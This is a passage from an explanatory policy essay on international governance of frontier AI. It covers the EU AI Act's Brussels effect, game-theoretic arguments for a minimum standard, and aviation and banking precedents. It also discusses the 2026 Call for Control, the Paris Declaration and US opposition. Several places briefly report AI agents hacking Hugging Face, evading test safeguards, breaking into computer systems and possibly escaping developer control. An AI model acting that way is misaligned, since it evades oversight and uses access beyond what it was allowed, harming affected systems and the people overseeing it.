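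Siegmann and Anderljung call a change near the start of development "early forking". It is expensive because companies have to do everything after it twice. The GDPR often forced companies to fork early, since it governs data collection, which comes before almost everything else. Even so, WhatsApp introduced some of the most criticised parts of its 2021 privacy update only for users outside Europe. Tesla complied more easily with European rules on driver assistance, restricting Autopilot in Europe through a software update and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

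The study therefore predicted that the effect would vary by AI product. Makers of medical devices usually sell one product worldwide, and any change that forced them to repeat their safety studies would be very costly, so they would probably follow European rules everywhere. Credit scoring and most government uses are too regional for that. Hiring tools fall in between. Employers might value a tool that has passed European checks, but the qualities of a good employee vary from place to place, and the Act's requirement that data reflect the place of use is another reason to make separate versions. Companies can add or remove a chatbot's disclosure notice so cheaply that only a fear of looking dishonest would make them keep it worldwide.

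A 2026 opinion piece in *The Brussels Times*, "Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?", makes a broader version of the argument, which concerns companies more than products. It suggests that running separate AI governance systems for different markets may be too complex and legally risky, and that global companies will find it safer to take the strictest major law as their benchmark.

### No European edition of a frontier model

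The draft Act had no chapter on models when Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, but they still thought a Brussels effect was likely for some models. This depended on whether compliance required changes as early as the initial training and whether the final law covered the models, which it does.

According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argued in an October 2025 post for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety, that the Code becomes the global baseline for the companies that signed it. In this argument, the Code's safety measures all apply to the model rather than to the systems built with it, and customising a model for each market would be too expensive.

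The Code's measures show why this is plausible. If a developer filters dangerous biology out of the training data, the model lacks that knowledge wherever people use it, and restoring it would require further training. Siegmann and Anderljung put the cost of training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, at about $4.6 million, and frontier models have since become far more expensive to train. Protection against theft is even harder to limit to Europe, because a thief who copies the parameters from a server in Virginia has the same model that Europeans use.

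Test results are also relevant outside the EU. If a developer learns while preparing its report for the AI Office that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it also knows this when it sells the model in Brazil. It could leave out the safeguards there, but it would struggle to defend that decision if it became public. Nestlé has faced criticism for applying lower standards in some developing countries, and Siegmann and Anderljung think AI companies are particularly exposed to such complaints from the press and their own staff.

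Customers also add some pressure. A company that builds a hiring tool on a language model may write European requirements into its contract with the model's developer. The developer can usually meet them more cheaply than each customer could, and it can then offer the same model to everyone.

Some sceptics accept part of this argument. Christoph (2026), also summarised by Schwab and colleagues, expects most companies to sell the same model everywhere and just provide fuller documentation in Europe. Frontier models are the exception, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. Christoph adds that the EU would have to specify its requirements early enough to influence how companies build these models.

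### No treaty required

Supporters prefer the market to a treaty mainly because the Act already exists. Bradford (2015) argued in *Exporting standards* that market forces alone can turn EU standards into global ones, without international institutions or the cooperation of other nations. A treaty on frontier AI would need both, especially the cooperation of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Almada doubts that the Act will match the GDPR's influence, but also considers treaties particularly unlikely while relations between the United States, the EU and China are so tense.

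The Act does not need either government's signature, and most of the big American developers signed the Code despite Washington's objections. The AI Office can also demand information from a developer, test a model itself, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. A new treaty body would have to wait years for these powers, if governments ever agreed to them. The AI Office's powers apply only within the EU, but if Iradukunda is right, a developer that has to fix a dangerous model for Europe will fix it for everyone.

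Iradukunda also sees a role for governments that have no frontier developer to regulate. A country such as Kenya could record serious AI incidents under the Code's categories of harm and report them to the AI Office, which has powers over the developer that Kenya lacks. This would give Kenya some influence over companies it cannot license or tax, but it would depend on European officials to act. Iradukunda concedes that in such arrangements the partner with more resources tends to set the agenda.

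A country could go further and copy the rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this most likely among countries that trade heavily with the EU, because those countries would want to spare their exporters a second set of requirements. They considered it plausible in China, which has borrowed from European law on chemicals, hazardous substances and data protection, though they did not expect the Chinese government to restrict the state's own use of AI. They thought it unlikely in the United States. Lobbying by companies that already comply might change that, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one earlier European rule that had spread this way, an environmental management scheme.

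The Code may be easier to copy than the Act, since a government can adopt its procedures without the rest of European product law. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, written about the first draft in 2024, expected the Code to become a basis for governing frontier AI far beyond the EU, because so many companies and experts had helped write it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide. Chatham House argued more modestly in August 2025 that many countries were turning away from binding rules on AI but could still learn from Europe's.

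### What the argument takes for granted

The European market can set a working minimum only if developers keep selling their best models there and don't launch them much later than elsewhere. Developers must also meet the Code mainly by changing the models themselves, because they can switch off other safeguards, such as output filters and user monitoring, for customers in other countries.

The AI Office has to enforce the rules well enough that companies follow them in Europe, because a duty they ignore there will not spread abroad. The EU must also keep those rules in place when Washington or European industry presses it to relax them. And the most dangerous models have to come from companies that want European customers, because a developer that sells nothing in the EU has little to lose there, even if people in other countries use its model widely.

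Other countries would also get the rules as the EU wrote them, though their people had no vote on them. The rules exclude military AI and let each company set its own limits on risk. The European market can supply the minimum that supporters want only if the rules cover the dangers that worry people in Nairobi or São Paulo.

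## The case for a narrower minimum standard agreed between states

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, calls for common standards for the most capable models and asks governments to consider an international institution to help verify them. The 22 leaders who signed it include William Ruto, the president of Kenya. Ursula von der Leyen also signed, although the Commission she leads already enforces the AI Act's rules on such models. People who favour this kind of agreement often value the Act, but they doubt that one jurisdiction can keep strict rules while other governments have reasons to offer developers looser ones. They therefore want many states to impose a short list of duties and leave everything else, including hiring tools, to national law.

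Julian Jacobs and AJ Mannan made an early version of this case in *European Union acts on artificial intelligence safety*, a 2024 commentary for OMFIF, a think tank on central banking. They call the Act "an initial foundation for global AI policy" but expect it to struggle against the AI race, and they fear that national laws will create a false sense of security. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, where each country's own rules on monitoring and security matter but cooperation between countries has been crucial to preventing the weapons' use.

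### Harm abroad, gains at home

A frontier model can do damage far from the country that allowed its release. If a developer in one country sells a model that finds software flaws automatically, criminals can use it against hospitals in any other. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote in his *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", a line Fitzgerald (2026) quotes in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. Rogue OpenAI agents recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

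The country that hosts the developer keeps most of the gains from a rushed release. Suppose that releasing a model a year early, without thorough testing, earns the host country €10 billion and causes expected damage of €30 billion, spread evenly over thirty countries, including the host. The host bears €1 billion of the damage and gains €9 billion overall, while the world loses €20 billion. A government that considers only its own citizens will allow the release.

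Competition also tempts countries to keep their rules weak, because under strict rules their developers may fall behind or leave. Jacobs and Mannan expect a race to the bottom, in which countries that want to win in AI keep restrictions low. In 2024 they already saw this in the United States, which regarded AI as vital to its military and economic dominance, and in the United Kingdom, which hoped AI would revive its economy after Brexit.

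Their example of how the race starts is not very convincing. They suggest that companies unwilling to disclose their training data might develop their models somewhere less restrictive. But a company that wants European customers gains little by moving its training abroad, since the Act would still apply to the model. The argument works better for conduct the Act doesn't cover, such as the military use of AI or a model a foreign company never offers in Europe.

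The same reasoning explains why the standard should be narrow. If a CV screener discriminates against applicants in Stuttgart, the victims live in Germany, and the German government has good reason to act. Indonesia can choose different rules for hiring software without harming anybody in Germany. Only harms that cross borders need a common rule, and those are mostly the ones the Act calls systemic risks. Governments should also find it easier to agree on a short list. They disagree about police use of facial recognition, but none of them wants a terrorist group to get help with a pathogen. The duties would also fall on only a few companies.

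### Two countries choose their rules

An example from game theory shows why good intentions may not be enough. Countries A and B each choose strict or lax rules for frontier models. The numbers show each country's overall result, including profits, security and harm, with A's listed first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

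If both are strict, each gets 3. If A alone relaxes its rules, A gets 4 because its developers pull ahead, and B gets 0 because it falls behind and suffers some of the harm. If both relax, each gets 1 because neither gains a lead and both face the danger.

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. A does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 1, when they could have had 3 by both being strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when both governments are careful and well informed, and a promise alone to be strict won't prevent it, because each country does better by breaking the promise.

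A penalty can change the result. Suppose having lax rules lowers a country's payoff by 2, for instance because other countries stop buying its AI products. A lone lax country now gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by staying strict. If both are lax, each gets 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than the 0 it would get by being strict alone. Strict rules are now better for each country whatever the other does, so both choose them and get 3.

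The penalty has to exceed what a country gains by relaxing its rules alone, though. If a lone lax country would get 6, perhaps because its lead brings a lasting military advantage, a penalty of 2 still leaves it with 4, which is more than the 3 it would get by staying strict. Only a penalty above 3 would keep it strict. With a penalty of 2, one country is likely to relax its rules while the other stays strict, since relaxing in response would leave the second country with −1 instead of 0.

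If only strict countries penalise lax ones, neither country faces a penalty when both are lax, and neither wants to become strict alone and get a payoff of 0. Such a penalty can sustain an existing agreement, but to start one, advocates need a group of countries willing to adopt strict rules at the same time.

Governments also deal with each other for decades, which makes cooperation easier. A country that relaxes its rules gains 1 in the first year, but if the other country does the same, the first gets 1 a year instead of 3 from then on. Fear of retaliation might keep both strict without any formal penalty, provided they care enough about the later years. Jacobs and Mannan describe AI as a winner-takes-all contest, in which a single year's lead could decide the winner. Nobody knows whether they are right, but a government that believes them will care little about retaliation.

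### When assurance is enough

The dilemma may be wrong to assume that each country does best as the only lax one. Suppose that a careless developer endangers its own country first, so that a lone lax country gets only 3, while two strict countries get 4 each. The other numbers stay the same. A now prefers strict rules if B is strict (4 rather than 3), and lax rules only if B is lax (1 rather than 0). Neither country has to threaten the other, but each needs good reason to believe that the other is strict.

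If A thinks that B will be strict with probability *p*, strict rules bring A an average of 4*p*, and lax rules bring 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Strict rules are therefore better for A when *p* is above one half. Inspections, shared test results and prompt incident reports can all raise A's confidence above that level. They would achieve much less in the prisoner's dilemma, where A relaxes its rules even if it is certain that B will be strict.

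Which example fits AI probably depends on the danger. A model that escapes its developer's control may well do its first damage in the developer's own country, so that country's government has a strong reason to prevent it. But a government might accept some risk that a model will be misused for cyberattacks if it can also use the model against its rivals. Governments may also disagree about which situation they are in. If A believes that caution benefits everyone and B believes that whoever leads will gain everything, B will relax its rules, and A will regret having trusted it.

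### Aviation audits the regulators

Air travel has had a minimum standard for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences as long as the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. Each country supervises its own airlines, and since 1999 ICAO has audited that supervision. Its auditors check, for example, whether a country has adequate aviation laws and enough trained inspectors, and whether it fixes the problems those inspectors find.

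ICAO cannot ground an airline, so the penalty comes from individual countries. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign regulators since 1992, and if a country fails, its airlines cannot start new services to the United States. In 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. The restrictions also applied to well-run Thai airlines, which gave those airlines a reason to press their government for better inspectors.

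Aviation uses both of the remedies in the examples. The audits give countries grounds to trust each other, and the loss of routes penalises countries with lax oversight. An AI agreement could copy the audits more easily than the penalty. A country can keep out a foreign aircraft it is worried about by refusing it permission to land, but a model can harm people in a country where nobody has ever bought it.

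### Basel sets a number

Bank regulators faced a temptation much like the one over AI, to keep rules loose so that domestic firms could compete. A bank that holds little capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs losses, can lend more cheaply and take business from foreign rivals, but if it fails, it can cause banks in other countries to fail too. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main industrial countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk, though any country could require more. A bank with €100 million in ordinary company loans needed €8 million in capital, while the same amount in mortgages required €4 million because mortgages counted at half their value.

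The agreement began in 1987, when American and British authorities settled on a common capital standard. Their banks resented competition from Japanese banks with thin capital. Foreign banks might now have to meet the standard to do business in New York and London, which gave Japan and the other countries a strong reason to negotiate. The Basel Committee has no legal power over anyone, yet more than a hundred countries eventually adopted its ratio.

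A group of willing countries might start an AI standard in the same way, but they would need something that outsiders want. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a much weaker start. In it, ministers from the two countries agree to explore sharing their testing practices and to seek more compatible international rules. The statement creates no legal obligations, and a developer elsewhere loses nothing by ignoring it.

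Basel also had a number, the capital ratio, that supervisors could work out from a bank's accounts. The Code of Practice has no equivalent, since each company defines its own tiers of risk. Training compute is a number too, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Even the capital ratio did not measure whether a bank could keep borrowing the money it needed to operate. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, comfortably met its capital requirements in the summer of 2007, but it lost access to that borrowing and needed emergency support from the Bank of England in September. A country could likewise meet an AI minimum standard and still miss a danger that the standard's drafters had not thought to measure.

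### Certificates for countries

Robert Trager and colleagues built on such precedents in their 2023 paper *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which proposed an international AI organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's regulator had adopted and enforced them. Governments would still supervise their own developers, as they do with airlines. Countries could then ban imports of goods that contain AI from an uncertified jurisdiction or rely on it anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to uncertified jurisdictions.

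Suppose Singapore has a certificate, but the company with the CV screener licenses its language model from a developer in a country without one. German employers could no longer buy the screener. The company would look for another model, and losing that customer would give the developer a reason to ask its government to join. Honest developers would suffer along with careless ones, as Thailand's airlines did.

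The penalty for staying out grows as more countries join. If the members buy a tenth of the world's AI products, a country loses little by staying out. If they buy most of them and also make the chips, it may lose more than it could gain by rushing development. This is the proposal's main attraction but also its main weakness, since the countries with the most to gain from a lead are the hardest to shut out. If the United States stayed out, members would have to do without American models, which might well hurt them more than it hurt the Americans. The certificates would also be only as reliable as the audits behind them, and auditors know much less about inspecting AI developers than about inspecting airlines. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI, as the Act does.

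### The treaty that states have signed

One binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signing alone does not bind a state to the treaty's duties. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. In September 2025, it still lacked the required ratifications.

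States that ratify the convention must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses call for a ban. They may go further, so the convention is a minimum standard in form. But its duties apply in full only to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state may choose its own way of addressing the risks. Private companies train most frontier models, so a state could ratify the convention without requiring any tests of those companies' models. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on AI systems that have not yet been released, and it sets no penalty for states that do too little.

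Governments on several continents were therefore able to agree on a text about AI, but it covers many subjects with flexible duties. Advocates of a narrow minimum want a few demanding duties instead. This might not be easier to agree on, because a short list of demanding duties would burden the countries with frontier developers more than a long list of flexible ones.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

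The Call has no legal force, but it is closer to what these advocates want. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026. There were 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries include Kenya, Finland, Norway, Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day the total was 21 countries and the European Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

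The signatories point out that AI systems have recently evaded test safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that require testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

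The leaders ask companies to adopt "mandatory" testing but don't say which law would make it mandatory. They ask only that the institution be explored, and they name no thresholds. But the outline closely matches the argument for a narrow minimum. It covers only frontier models, and the promise of expertise for every region addresses a worry that countries such as Kenya would otherwise have to take other people's test results on trust.

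The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Japan were not on the list at the launch. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the US government was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time. Few of the signatories have a frontier developer of their own, so most of them, in the terms of the example, suffer from lax regulation elsewhere and have little to gain from lax regulation at home.

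### The Paris Declaration

Some of the developers joined in seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, when governments and companies signed a text at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The Dutch list of signatories has nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also has nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six states but a tenth company, Sakana AI. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta are also missing from the list.

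The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

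The table sets both texts beside Article 55, which contains the Act's duties on systemic risk.

| | Article 55 of the AI Act | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Binding in the EU, with fines | None | None |
| **Testing** | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Mandatory testing before release | Common evaluation framework; rigorous internal adversarial testing |
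| **Outside evaluation** | Not in the article; the Code adds it, with exceptions | Independent evaluators with sufficient access | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| **Incident reports** | Developer to AI Office, without undue delay | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Common classification and timely sharing among governments and companies |
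| **Security** | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | No specific demand | Incentives for security from the design phase; no specific duty against theft |
| **Shutdown** | Not in the article; the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model | No specific demand | Developers build shutdown mechanisms, also for training and internal use |

Both international texts go further than Article 55 on outside evaluation, and the Declaration also goes further on shutdown. But a developer can keep the promises it made in Paris without changing much. It need only support outside evaluation in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", and the safety standards it must follow are those that national authorities set or recognise, so a developer in a country with weak standards would comply by meeting them. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text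 was too weak, and Stanciuc's report notes that there are no shared limits on risk.

Most of the promises the signatories made in Paris would help in the case where assurance is enough. Shared test results and early warnings give each government a better idea of what happens elsewhere, but a government that expects a lasting advantage from being first would lose nothing by breaking its word. In one passage relevant to that harder case, governments recognise that their laws should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". If courts could make a developer pay for damage abroad, the host country would gain less from rushing. In the earlier example, a developer that had to cover the full €30 billion would not release its model for a gain of €10 billion. But companies can rarely pay for a catastrophe, so liability would work best for much smaller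 harms.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has signed both texts and also wants a permanent body. In September 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts and said that it would evaluate models before release. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) also reports that Mark Carney, the prime minister, had suggested a body similar to the Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs.

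Carney led the board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It cannot compel its members, but they agree on policies, review how well each member applies them, and publish the results. In June 2026, after a US export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 crisis. According to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, he took it as a warning about depending on a small number of powerful models, much as banks had once depended on each other.

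The Financial Stability Board shows that a body without legal powers can start quickly and still have influence. But it leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors, whereas Solomon's board would examine individual models. The board would need skilled testers, and developers or their governments would have to give it access to unreleased models. Testing also wouldn't remove the danger Carney described in June, because even a safe model can become unavailable overnight if a government bans its export.

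The plan has support from campaigners who want the AI Act fully enforced. In an open letter that Uuk describes, CeSIA and two other organisations, along with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to back Canada's board. They also asked the EU to pursue its inquiries into AI incidents, and to impose fines and remove models from the market if necessary.

Solomon said on 3 December 2026 that Canada wanted something in place very quickly, though he still had no board to announce (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The UN secretary-general has also called for quick action, according to the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to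 secure rules against loss of control, but describes American and Chinese participation as necessary.

China has shown some interest. Carney and President Xi Jinping met on 17 November and agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian account of their meeting mentions no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). In a summit speech in Shenzhen the next day, Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). The EU now also places some hope in the US Congress, where the Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen sees an opening there for talks on global rules, though she expects them to take time.

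## The case against a single standard

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so an international agreement would be worth much less without the United States, and the US government does not want one. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In his view, each country should decide for itself, and common rules would hold back innovation and reduce strategic advantage. Some scholars object for a different reason. They think nobody yet knows which rules work, so they would rather let several regimes run side by side so that governments can learn from each other.

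### Washington's position

Kratsios holds that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. By local he seems to mean national, since the administration has also backed attempts to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws. He would update each sector's existing rules, so that the authority that approves medical scanners, for instance, also deals with the AI inside them. Companies could then roughly predict future rules. He thinks that policies based on speculative risks entrench large companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy, and that control in the name of safety could end in tyranny. He cites nuclear power as a warning because its promise went unrealised for decades.

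Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. If testing and paperwork cost €5 million a year, a company with a turnover of €10 billion spends 0.05 percent of its turnover on them, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million spends 50 percent. A minimum standard for frontier models would mostly avoid this problem, because any company with enough money to train such a model can also afford the testing.

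The United States also has AI exports to protect. According to Kratsios, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live in other countries. He offered governments American chips, models and data centres as the basis of their own "AI sovereignty". An international body that could delay a model's release would threaten those exports.

The administration has spent much of 2026 recruiting other governments to its view. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged them to pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to new technology without building every part of it at home, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that thirty-five economies signed the accompanying statement, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*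 (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

In September the United States asked the G20 countries not to create any new bodies for governing AI. Stan (2026) notes in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that it proposed no rules of its own and only opposed institutions that could write them. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), all the members then agreed on the "Carolina principles", under which governments use existing sector rules where they can and write new rules only for what is new. The EU belongs to the G20 and still has the AI Act, so the principles evidently leave room for very different laws.

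President Trump went further at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). But he added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

### The race with China

Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back against China. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China's diplomacy on AI governance at the United Nations threatens the American lead.

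Suppose the United States and China both promise to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test. An American model fails, and its developer delays it for six months. A Chinese model fails too, but its developer releases it anyway, and nobody outside China learns of the result. The United States has lost its lead for very little gain in safety. A government that cannot check on its rival has good reason to refuse to make such a promise. Supporters of a minimum standard reply that this is an argument for inspections, but inspections need an international body, and Washington opposes new ones.

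The administration may also reject the assumption behind the prisoner's dilemma, that two strict countries do better (3 each) than two lax ones (1 each). If the American government believes that the dangers are small and the gains enormous, it might value two lax regimes at 5. It would then have nothing to gain from an agreement, however well inspectors enforced it, though a serious accident might change its mind.

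In practice the United States has accepted some common terms. It signed the New Delhi summit declaration along with China, the EU and many others, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" on the same day that Trump denounced globalist regulation.

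None of these terms gives an outside body power over an American company, and Washington seems unwilling to accept any that would. Beijing sounds more flexible. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position.

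A more basic problem with the principle that governance should be local is that harm can cross borders. If criminals use an American model to shut down a hospital in Nairobi, the patients had no say in the American policy that governed it. Local control for Kenya would therefore have to include some influence over that model.

### Europe's own critics

Some of the Act's harshest opponents are European, and they worry less about sovereignty than about falling behind. In September 2025, when the high-risk rules were still due to apply in August 2026, Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* argued that the Act and the GDPR together would make Europe miss the AI transformation. In 2024, American companies produced 40 large foundation models, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three.

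These counts are weak evidence against the Act. They cover 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Fear of coming rules might have deterred some investors, but Europe's developers also had much less money than their American rivals. The Act also covers American models sold in Europe as well as French ones. Silicon Continent makes a better argument from the GDPR's record. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, has said that the GDPR raised European companies' data costs by 20 percent relative to American ones. An AI law could do similar damage, but the 20 percent figure covers only the GDPR.

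The post also describes an American entrepreneur whose software adapts lessons to what each child finds difficult. He told the blog that he would stay out of Europe because his product would soon be illegal there. But the Act bans only one feature it is likely to have, inferring pupils' emotions. The rest would probably count as high-risk, and the company could assess its own compliance, as the maker of a CV screener can. Still, European schools lose the product even if the entrepreneur stays away because he misunderstands the law.

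FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and the United Kingdom reported delayed launches, and a third had removed features to comply. The institute organises investment conferences and is hardly neutral about regulation. The figure also combines British and EU firms, so it cannot be used to separate the Act's effects from those of other laws.

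Draghi wanted the high-risk rules suspended until their drawbacks were clearer, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them. He also wanted regulators to judge models after the fact, by their real capabilities and demonstrated risks. That suits tutoring software, because teachers can notice and correct its mistakes, but a model that might help somebody make a pathogen could cause a catastrophe before regulators had judged it.

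Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter inside the Commission, now doubts that AI should be regulated at all. He thinks closing specific legal gaps would have been better than betting on "one big throw". A narrow minimum standard fits that advice rather well. But Mazzini also complains that lawmakers hurriedly added the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release, and that chapter is the part of the Act a minimum standard would most likely borrow.

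Defenders of the Act reply that constant revision does harm too. Margrethe Vestager, who helped get it passed as a commissioner, warned that reopening the text "way too soon" would reduce public trust, and the German MEP Axel Voss said that endless talk of rewriting created uncertainty, according to CEPA, a think tank. A company that spent money to meet a deadline also has reason to resent a delay that benefits a rival that ignored it.

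### Countries that cannot bind the developers

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers cannot control how American and Chinese companies build their models, and that they harm themselves by trying. "Middle powers" is his term for the many countries that have no frontier developer but will have to live with frontier models.

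He accepts much of the theory behind the Brussels effect, including the point that developers cannot build a wholly separate model for Europe. He also calls the safety chapter of the Code of Practice a very effective tool. But he doubts that the EU will enforce it once a duty seriously burdens a developer, because the developer can then ask the US government for help and Europe has to fear retaliation. He thinks the GDPR succeeded partly because officials could settle such matters while few politicians or voters were paying attention, which is no longer possible with AI regulation.

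Some later events support him. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that on 24 July Trump threatened a trade investigation over what he called the EU's practice of "robbing" American companies. The same procedure led to tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. The dispute with the EU concerned competition law, but fines under the AI Act could provoke the same response.

Leicht also doubts that acting together would give these countries more power. He discusses a paper by two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, in which middle powers would go as far as threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to force concessions from the United States. He admires its honesty about what real pressure would take but thinks the plan is hopeless, because any member could gain a lot by abandoning the others. He adds that the campaign for foreign control lets American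 opponents portray every safety proposal as a European import, and that it asks governments to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause while their own economies are at risk.

Leicht would have middle powers govern deployment instead. A country that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks would pay to secure its hospitals and power grid, whatever developers abroad decide. It would also prepare for the possibility that AI replaces many of its workers while the profits go to American companies it cannot tax. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. These countries may also have some advantages as regulators. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) suggests that a state where no big developer dominates faces less competition for scarce experts and less risk that officials will leave to work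 for the companies they supervise.

Leicht's critics answer that some dangers are very hard to control at the point of use. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce them, and if it can, people can generate them in any country where the model is available. Schwab and colleagues found that the twenty jurisdictions they studied prohibit what people do with AI nearly four times as often as they prohibit what a system can do. Prohibitions on use apply only after somebody has used the model to do harm.

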